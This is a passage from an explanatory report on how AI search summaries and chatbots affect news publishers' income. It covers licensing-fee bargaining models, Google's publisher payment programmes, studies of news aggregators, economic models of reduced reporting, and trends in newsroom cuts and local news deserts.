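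| Situation | Publisher's income with a deal, before the fee | Publisher's income without a deal | Platform's gain | Fee from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The publisher can refuse summaries and stay in search | 94 | 100 | 10 | 8 |
| Refusing also removes it from search | 94 | 40 | 10 | −22 |
| Other sites carry the same facts | 94 | 94 | 1 | 0.5 |

If the publisher would also lose its search listing by refusing summaries, it would earn only 40 without a deal. Accepting summaries for free leaves it 54 better off than refusing, so the formula gives a price of ½(10 − 54) = −22, meaning that in theory the publisher would pay the platform 22. Search engines don't normally charge for ordinary listings, so in practice the price is zero, and the publisher accepts a loss of 6 because refusing would cost it 60.

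If other sites carry the same facts, the publisher loses the 6 whether it signs or not, because the platform can write the summary from their articles. The platform gains only 1 by adding the publisher as a source. The fee is ½(1 − 0) = 0.5, which leaves the publisher with 94.5. The UK opt-out can move a publisher out of the second row of the table, but the platform can still get a widely reported story from other sites.

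The formula works only if a deal would leave the two sides better off in total. If the platform gained 4 from summaries that cost the publisher 6, the publisher would need at least 6 to agree and the platform would pay no more than 4, so they would do better without a deal. Negotiating costs can also make a deal not worth doing. When the total gain is 1, as in the last row, legal bills of 0.6 on each side would add up to 1.2, which is more than the deal is worth.

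The law also affects the price, because an AI company may be able to copy the articles without permission and risk a lawsuit. Suppose a publisher has a one-in-four chance of winning damages of 12. If both sides would spend the same amount on lawyers, the formula gives a fee of 3, which is what the company would expect to pay in damages. A publisher that can't afford to sue poses no such risk. This may be why a company can end up paying The New York Times a great deal for a licence and the Courier nothing.

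Publishers can raise the fee by bargaining together. In a hypothetical case, two sites have the same story, and each earns 100 without summaries and 94 with them. The platform gains 15 if it can use either site and 16 if it can use both. If each site negotiates separately while the other stays in, each gets a fee of 0.5. If they negotiate together and can both withdraw, the total fee is ½(16 + 12) = 14, or 7 each. Competition law may prevent publishers from bargaining together.

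### Who gets deals

The contracts broadly fit the model. An interviewee quoted by the Reuters Institute said that OpenAI appears to sign one publisher in each country, usually the largest, while Google signs a few more and Amazon and Microsoft try marketplaces. Eugene Huang, a co-founder of ProRata, cited reports that OpenAI wants the top two publishers in each market. Either way, once a chatbot has a big national paper's account of a national story, paying for another adds little.

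AP has sold its work to OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. Ehsan linked the Anthropic contract to election night in the United States, when AP counts votes across the country. Few organisations can do that, so an AI company that needs fast results has few other suppliers. But AP's stories also appear on many other websites, so AI companies may be paying more for speed and reliability than for the text.

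People Inc's experience suggests that blocking AI crawlers can lead to negotiations. Its chief executive, Neil Vogel, said in 2025 that AI companies approached the publisher about deals after it used Cloudflare to block their crawlers. He complained that the publisher couldn't block Google's crawler in the same way.

None of this proves that scarcity sets the price. Large publishers are also better able to sue, have bigger archives and cost less to negotiate with per article. An AI company might sign deals with them for any of those reasons, or to please politicians and regulators.

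Local newspapers usually get licensing deals through a large owner. Gannett's 2025 contract with Perplexity covers more than 200 local American titles, and Reach, which owns many regional papers, has a contract with Amazon. Axios used OpenAI's money to open local newsrooms, which may compete with papers already in those cities. In The European's *AI firms are paying millions for journalism*, the analyst Ulrike Langer described a two-tier market in which the substantial sums go to news agencies and the largest publishers. Independent weeklies have the most to gain from collectives, but a collective must first find buyers.

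### What Google pays

Fortune (2024) reported that in October 2024 Google was putting advertisements in AI Overviews and said it would not share the revenue with the publishers it cited. Google now runs several payment programmes with easily confused names and purposes.

| Programme | What Google pays for | Reported size |
|---|---|---|
| Extended News Previews | Display of press content in Search, including its AI features | Over 5,500 European publications |
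| News Showcase | Publishers' participation in Google News | Over 2,800 partners |
| News AI pilot | Wider content rights, delivery and experimental features | Over 200 publications |
| AI contribution pilot | Content that contributes significantly to an AI answer | About 100 publishers |

The first three sizes date from June 2026 and come from *Google's ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem* by Erickson, Google's head of government affairs. Google began the News AI pilot in December 2025, testing AI-generated article overviews and audio briefings on publishers' Google News pages, according to its *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships*. It expanded the programme again in October 2026, according to MediaPost's *Google Pays News Publishers For Content, Expands AI Pilot* (2026).

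The AI contribution pilot is the closest thing to a market price for grounding in Google Search. A publisher accepts the terms in Search Console, and Google pays when it judges that the publisher's content contributed significantly to an answer in AI Overviews, AI Mode or the Gemini app. *Google Search Console Testing Paying Publishers For Use Of Content In AI* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes the help document, which excludes pages that Google uses only to confirm facts or add links after generating the answer. Google could therefore link to the Courier under an answer about the fire doors without paying it.

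The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews* put the number of publishers in the scheme at about 100. According to passages quoted in Schwartz's *Google Paying About 100 Publishers 0.1% Of Ad Revenue* (2026), several small and midsize sites received payments equal to less than 0.1 percent of their advertising revenue. Some smaller sites earned under $1,000 over several months. Another publisher earned $50,000 to $60,000 in a few months, and one early participant was earning more than $1 million a year.

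If the Courier sold £150,000 of advertising a year, a payment of 0.1 percent would be £150, or about a day's pay for a reporter. The payment also looks small beside the likely loss of revenue from lower traffic. If summaries reduce a site's visits by 2 percent, near the low end of the earlier estimates, and advertising revenue falls in proportion, the payment would replace a twentieth of the lost revenue.

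In *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely*, Abu-Fadel (2026) reports that participants told The Information that subjects with a devoted audience and little competing coverage, such as anime and gaming, tended to earn more. This matches the model's prediction for sources that are hard to replace. The evidence is thin, though, because Google hasn't published its formula and the participants were guessing from their monthly totals.

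The timing fits the model less well, because Google began paying for AI use before publishers could leave AI Overviews without losing search visibility, and the formula puts the price at zero in that situation. Pressure from regulators may explain the payments. The European Commission opened its investigation in the same month that Google announced the News AI pilot, and the CMA proposed its rule seven weeks later. *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) quotes critics who called the contribution scheme a "legal fig leaf". Google said it was an early pilot to learn how best to reward high-quality content.

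What Google calls its agreements with publishers may also matter in court. Press Gazette said the December 2025 agreements were not licensing deals, but the Financial Times said its own agreement licensed its journalism when it joined in February 2026 (Tobitt, 2026, *Google promises ‘more focused deals’ with news publishers*). American courts can count lost licence fees against a fair use defence, so Google has a reason to avoid creating evidence that AI companies normally buy licences for grounding.

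### The conditions on Google's money

Google has reportedly threatened to exclude publishers from its pilot AI deals if they opt out of AI Overviews (Tobitt, *‘Travesty’ if publishers don’t take up chance to opt out*, July 2026). This account is second-hand, and Google doesn't seem to have responded to it publicly.

Google did respond to a related report in June. The Information, citing an unnamed source, said that publishers joining the News AI pilot had to give Google broad rights over their content, which could include training. It added that publishers that declined would eventually lose their annual fee for appearing in Google News, because Google planned to end that programme. PYMNTS's *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training* reports that a Google spokesperson said the company was expanding its partnerships through the pilot as people's news preferences changed.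 The statement gives a possible reason for replacing the old programme but neither confirms nor denies the reported terms.

Under the design of the AI contribution pilot, a publisher that leaves AI Overviews and AI Mode would receive no payment for them because it would contribute nothing to them, though it might still earn from the Gemini app. The News AI pilot, however, also pays for features in Google News. If Google withdrew that money because a publisher left AI Overviews, it would be using Google News payments to discourage publishers from leaving AI Overviews.

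The model shows how this could lower the price. Suppose the publisher that can refuse summaries for a fee of 8 also receives 5 from a separate Google programme, which is worth 5 to Google. If it would lose that payment by opting out, its income without a deal is still 100, but its income with a deal, before the AI fee, rises from 94 to 99. The fee falls from 8 to 5.5 because the publisher, though still free to refuse, would give up the programme payment by doing so.

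The UK rule may not prevent this, because losing a payment is different from being ranked lower in search. The CMA could still argue that the condition undermines the controls, especially if a publisher depended on the money, but it would need to see the contracts to judge that.

### Whether paid partners get better treatment

There is little public evidence that a licensing deal leads an AI company to cite a publisher more often or describe its reporting more accurately, either of which might persuade the publisher to accept a low fee. In a test published in March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight chatbots excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 publishers and asked them to identify the article, publisher, date and link. The chatbots answered more than 60 percent of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, and a licensing deal did not guarantee a correct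 answer. ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the San Francisco Chronicle, whose owner, Hearst, had a contract with OpenAI.

The test is now old, and ten excerpts are too few to give a reliable rate for one newspaper. Most people also don't ask a chatbot to identify the source of a paragraph. But the result suggests that payment doesn't guarantee correct attribution, since a contract may let the company use an article without improving the software that retrieves it.

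It is harder to establish whether partners appear more often, because AI companies tend to sign publishers that are already prominent. A high citation count might have nothing to do with the contract. A fair test would track the same questions before and after a deal and compare the partner with similar publishers that hadn't signed, but nobody seems to have published one.

A publisher can ask for specific terms. Le Monde said that Perplexity would insert a link each time it used one of the newspaper's articles in an answer. Le Monde can check that promise by asking Perplexity questions, but checking a promise of accuracy would require someone to read the answers.

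## What happens to the incentive to report

A licence fee raises a publisher's income, but the publisher doesn't have to spend it on reporting. A publisher has a financial reason to investigate a story only if it expects to earn more by doing so than by leaving the story alone. AI answers can change that comparison even for a profitable publisher.

### What one investigation earns

Nearly all the cost of a news story comes before anyone reads it. The Courier's reporter spent four months on the fire doors, but the paper can show the finished article to another thousand people for almost nothing. A rival or an AI service can repeat the facts just as cheaply. Many people who benefit from the reporting also never pay for it. If the council repairs the doors or gets its £410,000 back, every family and taxpayer in Eastholme gains, whether or not they read the Courier.

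Economists call news a public good, which markets usually supply too little of. Newspapers addressed this by using articles to attract readers and charging advertisers to reach them. *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem* (Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet, 2025) calls this a "peculiar, but workable" solution. It depends on readers coming to the newspaper.

Suppose a national newspaper spends £50,000 on an investigation that attracts 2 million visits, and earns 3p from each. It takes in £60,000 and makes a profit of £10,000. If AI answers remove a quarter of the visits, it takes in £45,000 and loses £5,000.

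An AI company could then pay the newspaper a flat £20,000 a year, or a penny for each of 800,000 answers that use the story.

| Situation | Profit without the investigation | Profit with it | Gain from investigating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | £0 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| A quarter of visits lost, no payment | £0 | −£5,000 | −£5,000 |
| A quarter lost, flat fee of £20,000 | £20,000 | £15,000 | −£5,000 |
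| A quarter lost, 1p per answer | £0 | £3,000 | £3,000 |

The flat fee doesn't change the decision, because the newspaper gets the £20,000 either way. Such a fee can still support reporting indirectly, since it may keep a paper open, and a publisher may want some good investigations to point to when the contract comes up for renewal. But only the payment tied to the story makes this investigation financially worthwhile on its own.

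Paying publishers by volume can further weaken the incentive to report. Suppose the AI company pays £30 for every article, and the newspaper can rewrite a press release for £20. If the newspaper spends its £50,000 on 2,500 rewrites, it earns £75,000. If it spends the money on the investigation instead, it produces one article and earns £30.

Even payment per answer doesn't reward accuracy. If the newspaper skipped £4,000 of legal and factual checks, its profit in the last row would rise from £3,000 to £7,000, unless the AI company noticed any errors and stopped using the newspaper's work.

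*Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026) argues that a marketplace that pays by the article or web page is paying for something people no longer consume, because AI answers break articles into separate facts and comments. It proposes paying for "blocks", short sentences that publishers can check for themselves. The Courier could then earn money each time an answer used its finding that nobody inspected the doors. But the regional site's rewrite contains the same finding, so the scheme would also need to establish who reported it first.

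### What happened when Google News left Spain

Publishers had a similar argument with Google about Google News, which collects headlines and short extracts from many outlets. Some people read only the headlines, so the service can replace visits to newspapers. Others find articles on sites they would not have thought to visit. Economists call the first effect substitution and the second discovery, and whether a publisher gains or loses traffic depends on which is larger.

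A Spanish law that took effect in January 2015 entitled newspapers to payment for extracts and didn't let them waive it. Google closed Google News in Spain on 16 December 2014. *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption* (Athey, Mobius and Pal, 2021) studied the closure using browsing records from people who used Microsoft products. It matched 2,317 Google News users with 2,317 people who hadn't used the service but read similar news in similar amounts after it closed, and compared what the two groups had read before the closure.

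While Google News was available, its users read about 20 percent more news in total and viewed about 10 percent more pages on publishers' sites. The effect depended on the outlet's size.

| Effect of Google News on page views | All pages | Articles | Home pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 largest outlets | No clear change | Up 20% | Down 14% |
| Smaller outlets | Up 26% | Up 45% | No clear change |

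Large newspapers had been the law's main advocates. The closure didn't increase their total traffic, but it brought readers back to their home pages, which earned a large share of their advertising revenue. Smaller outlets lost readers who had found them through Google. Former Google News users also read less breaking news and less about subjects their favourite papers covered poorly.

Calzada and Gil (2020), in *What Do News Aggregators Do?*, reached a similar result with different data. Daily visits to Spanish news outlets fell by 8 to 14 percent, with larger losses at smaller outlets, and advertising revenue seems to have fallen too. They also found that Axel Springer's withdrawal of extracts in Germany reduced visits to its outlets by 8 percent. Springer reported much larger losses, but it counted only traffic from Google.

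These studies are good evidence that an aggregator can bring publishers more readers than it takes, but weaker evidence about how it affects reporting. Athey and colleagues point out that if small outlets mostly copy larger ones, sending readers to the small outlets could reduce the reward for original work. In Eastholme, though, the weekly might do the reporting and a bigger site copy it.

An AI answer also gives readers much more than a headline and two lines of text, so more of them should read it instead of visiting the source. Some sites can still gain more from readers who discover them through AI answers than they lose this way. Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, studied 105,012 communities on the discussion site Reddit from January 2024 to July 2025. Google doesn't use Reddit's adult communities in AI Overviews, so they served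 as the comparison group. After AI Overviews expanded to six more countries in August 2024, daily comments in the other communities rose by 12 percent relative to the adult ones.

The increase in comments was 2.3 times as large in communities devoted to opinions and experiences as in those devoted to facts. A reader can learn the capital of France from a summary but may still want to read a discussion of what living in Paris is like. The extra increase disappeared once Google introduced the conversational AI Mode.

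This offers newspapers only limited reassurance, because comments aren't income and anything else that favoured ordinary communities over adult ones after August 2024 would distort the result. Zhang and colleagues also found no clear change in the number of new posts, the closest thing on Reddit to new reporting. The main findings of the fire-door story fit easily into a summary too, although a reader might still open the article for the interviews with parents.

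### What the economic models predict

The models of AI and content production mostly predict less original reporting, but for different reasons. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet assume that news producers earn money only from the time people spend on their sites. AI services and other platforms take a share, λ, of the time people spend looking for news. If all news is true, the amount of new information is:

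new information = [(1 − λ) × v/c]^(1/(ε − σ))

Here v is the value readers put on new information and c is the cost of producing it. ε measures how steeply costs rise as producers report more, and σ measures how strongly readers' attention responds to more news. A higher λ means less reporting for any values of these parameters that the model allows.

The paper's graphs use values that make the exponent 1. With those values, if λ rises from 0.2 to 0.4, producers keep 60 percent of readers' time instead of 80, and reporting at first falls by a quarter. Because old information keeps going out of date, society's stock of useful information also shrinks, eventually settling about 19 percent lower. The stock falls by less than a quarter because news becomes more valuable, relative to its cost, as it gets scarcer.

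If λ goes above about one half, reporting can't replace information as fast as it goes out of date, and the stock of information shrinks to nothing. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet call this "information collapse". They chose the values to illustrate the model, not to match data about newspapers, so the threshold of one half isn't a forecast.

In the model, AI can also make information easier to find and use. That could reduce a reporter's costs, but it could also reduce the value of having a story first, so it could increase or decrease reporting. The possible loss of value extends a paradox that Stiglitz and Sanford Grossman described in 1980. If market prices already reflected all available information, nobody would pay to gather any, and prices would have no information to reflect. Stiglitz told Fortune (2026) that the new paper applies this reasoning to AI.

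The model's biggest omission is other sources of income, namely subscriptions and licence fees from AI companies. It also gives producers no reputation to protect. A newspaper that depends on subscribers could be much safer than the model implies.

Liu and Zhu's *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization* (2026) predicts that AI services will change what publishers cover. In the model, a publisher divides limited space between information everyone values and material for a particular audience. A poor AI service has no effect, while a better one forces publishers to lower their prices even before anyone switches to it. Once the service is reliable enough to attract readers, those without a strong attachment to the publisher leave first, so the publisher concentrates on those who remain. The Courier, for example, might run fewer investigations and more columns for readers who already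 dislike the council.

In one version of the model, publishers hold back broadly useful information partly because it would improve the AI's answers, and this can happen even before any readers leave. The effect is weaker when many publishers compete. Liu and Zhu don't test the model on data.

*Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) considers payment for work used to train AI. It argues that creators have too little incentive to produce work if AI companies can use it for free. Giving every creator strong property rights would still leave the incentive too low, it argues, because a powerful AI company could hold down the price. The most original creators would fare worst because the company prefers representative material, an effect the paper calls the "originality penalty".

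This seems to contradict the earlier bargaining model, in which a publisher with few substitutes earns more. The two models probably describe different purchases. A company training an AI model may want a lot of typical prose, while a company answering the parent's question needs the one article that reports whether anyone inspected the doors.

Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that bargains for all creators and divides the money according to what each contributes, paying more for original work. In their model, this restores the right incentives, but only because the intermediary knows everyone's contribution and serves its members faithfully. A real collective would have to estimate what the Courier's story was worth, and its largest members might want to influence that estimate.

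### What newspapers have changed so far

*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, by Zhao and Berman, provides the best measurements of output. It also examines what large newspapers put on their pages and whom they tried to hire. The study compares 30 newspaper sites with 100 large retail sites before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

| Measure | Change at newspapers relative to the comparison group |
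|---|---|
| Page elements that mark articles and sections | Down 31% |
| Interactive elements, such as buttons and forms | Up 68% |
| Advertising and tracking elements | Up 50% |
| Editorial job advertisements | Up relative to other jobs at the same publishers |

The 31 percent decrease in the first row is in pieces of page code, which a redesign can change, so it doesn't mean that newspapers published 31 percent fewer articles. The result also falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance after a correction for testing several measures. A separate count of web addresses shows a moderate decrease in new text pages. Neither count is evidence that these newspapers used AI to publish many more articles.

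Newspapers advertised fewer jobs overall, but editorial jobs fell more slowly than the rest, so their share of advertisements grew. Advertisements also don't show how many journalists newspapers employed. The hiring evidence gives no sign that AI had reduced demand for journalists more than for other newspaper staff, but most of the study period predates AI Overviews.

More recent evidence consists mainly of announcements. *Business Insider to cut 25% of staff* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 3 December that Business Insider was cutting about a quarter of its staff as AI answers eroded its search traffic. The site plans to organise its work around franchises led by individual journalists. According to *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI* (Keierleber, 2026), executives at McClatchy, an American newspaper company, told employees in November that the local journalism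 it had long relied on was no longer a viable business.

Executives have reasons to blame AI for cuts they might have made anyway. *Journalism job cuts in 2026 tracked* (Tobitt, 2026) is a running list of job losses in Britain and the United States. It includes staff cut at Sherwood News when its owner, a financial technology company, was reducing jobs by 10 percent. A total of such losses wouldn't show how many AI caused.

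A licensing deal doesn't guarantee that journalists will keep their jobs either. The Washington Post, which has agreements with OpenAI and Google, laid off more than 300 journalists in early 2026, according to *The lost newspaper jobs of 2025*. The layoffs alone don't show whether the Post would have cut more jobs without the licensing money.

Most of the decline in American newspapers happened before generative AI. Athey and colleagues cite trade figures showing that newspaper advertising revenue fell 57 percent in real terms between 2000 and 2009. Newspaper employment fell 75 percent, from 365,460 in 2005 to 91,550, according to a report by Northwestern University's Medill journalism school that Fortune (2025) described.

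The decline may now be speeding up. The number of American counties with no local source of news rose from just over 150 in 2005 to 212 in 2025, according to the Local News Initiative's *The State of Local News 2025* (2025). That is an average of about three a year. The Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026) reports that the number rose by 26 over the following year, to 238, as nearly three newspapers closed each week. Medill's *Local news deserts skyrocket as newspaper closures escalate* (2026) calls this the largest annual rise in at least five years.

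Newspaper closures and cuts to reporting staff have coincided with the fall in search traffic, and small publishers have lost the largest share of their traffic. But a newspaper that closed in 2026 may have been failing for a decade. To isolate the effect of AI, a researcher could compare papers that had depended heavily on Google with similar papers that hadn't, and check whether the first group closed or cut reporters sooner. No such study seems to exist yet.

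There is even less evidence about paywalls. Two local journalists interviewed for *They Think AI Can Do More Than It Actually Can* (2026) believed that AI summaries made readers less willing to pay. Nobody seems to have measured whether publishers have responded by putting more articles behind paywalls or by removing paywalls. The CMA expects its rule on Google to improve the "quality and availability of web content", so it too will need to measure what publishers produce, not just how many opt out.

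### The case that reporting will hold up

AI may do the most harm to publishers that do little original reporting. If a chatbot can rewrite the Courier's story in two seconds, a site that employs people to rewrite other papers' stories has little left to sell. But a chatbot can't visit eleven schools and check the doors, so as rewriting becomes almost worthless, publishers have more reason to spend their money on finding out things only a reporter can.

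Many publishers say they intend to do more original reporting, even though they expect to lose search traffic. The 280 media leaders in 51 countries surveyed by the Reuters Institute expected search referrals to fall by 43 percent in three years, according to the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*. The share planning more original investigations and on-the-ground reporting exceeded the share planning less by 91 percentage points, VideoWeek (2026) reported. They were giving lower priority to general news and service journalism, such as practical advice.

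Trusted publishers could also gain from worry about AI-generated misinformation, because a newspaper's name may be worth more if people can no longer tell which pages AI made up. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet cite field evidence from Campante and colleagues (2025) that this worry reduced trust in news generally but increased demand for the most trusted sources.

Subscriptions also make a publisher less dependent on visits. Suppose 400 people subscribe because of the £50,000 investigation, and each brings in £50 that the newspaper wouldn't otherwise have had. That adds £20,000, which turns the £5,000 loss into a £15,000 profit. Even if a quarter of those people never subscribe because of the lost visits, the newspaper still makes £10,000.

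AI can also reduce the cost of reporting. It can search thousands of council invoices or transcribe a long meeting, which gives a reporter more time to pursue reluctant sources. In the example, the investigation breaks even after losing a quarter of its visits if its cost falls by 10 percent, from £50,000 to £45,000. If the cost falls to £35,000, the newspaper earns its original £10,000 profit.

These arguments are strongest for large newspapers with loyal subscribers and stories nobody else has. They are weaker for the Courier. Its exclusive lasts until the regional site rewrites it on Friday, and people in Eastholme who have never visited the paper's website are unlikely to subscribe. AI can help its reporter search records, but somebody still has to visit the schools and pay the libel lawyer.

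A shift towards investigations also requires money. Newspapers have often paid for expensive reporting with income from cheap, popular material such as television listings. If AI answers replace the listings, a newspaper may have to cancel a four-month investigation it can no longer afford. The survey recorded what executives planned in the winter of 2025–26, and they may not be able to fund the extra reporting.

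### Whether weaker reporting makes AI answers worse

If newspapers report less, AI services will eventually have less to draw on. For example, if no reporter checks whether a council had a building's fire doors inspected, a model can't discover by searching for sources that nobody inspected them. It may instead rely on the council's press release or a two-year-old article, and give a wrong answer that cites credible sources.

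Worse answers could limit the damage if people noticed them and went back to newspapers. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet think errors are already slowing the move to AI. In their view, the danger grows as AI gets better at repeating what reporters have found, because people then have less reason to consult the original. But readers are less likely to notice a missing story than a wrong date. If the Courier had closed before its reporter requested the records, the parent could ask about the doors, read that the council had paid for inspections at all eleven schools, and have no reason to doubt it.

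Training could suffer as well. Dai and colleagues describe a "curse of precision", in which a good model leads more people to write with AI, and their work becomes more alike and less useful for training later models. In their account, a company can end up with a worse model even if it keeps buying new work from people. In the better-known problem of model collapse, a model deteriorates after training on its own output.

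Evidence supports some of the steps in this process. Research cited by Zhang and colleagues found that the number of questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other, fell 25 percent within six months of ChatGPT's release. People were contributing less to a source AI companies use, although programmers who answer questions for free have different motives from a newspaper's owner.

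*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) found signs of AI use in 9.1 percent of recent articles in a large sample. Newspapers with a circulation below 100,000 averaged 8.5 percent, but half of them were below 3 percent, so a minority accounted for much of the use in that group. In examples from individual reporters, articles with AI use had fewer specific details and vaguer references to time than the same reporters' older work. An AI service needs those details to answer a question about a particular council's contract. But a few reporters' articles can't show how much AI has changed newspapers generally.

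False stories could add to the problem if they are cheap to produce. In the second part of Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model, producers can publish false stories that some readers can't recognise. In the simplest version, if half of readers can recognise them, producers publish none as long as a false story costs at least half as much as a true one. If it costs only 40 percent as much, false stories make up more than half of new information, with the σ used in the paper's graphs. The model leaves out the reputations and libel lawyers that newspapers have and anonymous websites may lack.

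No published study appears to show both that AI answers reduce reporting and that the loss of reporting makes later answers worse. The error rates that the BBC and the EBU measured can't show this, because assistants made many of the errors even when they had an accurate article to work from. In the BBC's own results, answers improved between the two rounds while the news industry was shrinking, so better software could hide the effect of poorer sources for years.

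Researchers could test whether AI answers get worse when local reporting disappears by studying American counties that have just lost their last local news source. They could ask AI services the same questions about council spending and schools in those counties and in similar ones that still have a newspaper, then check the answers against public records. They would need to repeat the questions for several years, because old articles will remain online after the newspapers have gone. They would also have to count what the answers leave out, which is harder than counting errors because somebody would first have to do the missing reporting.
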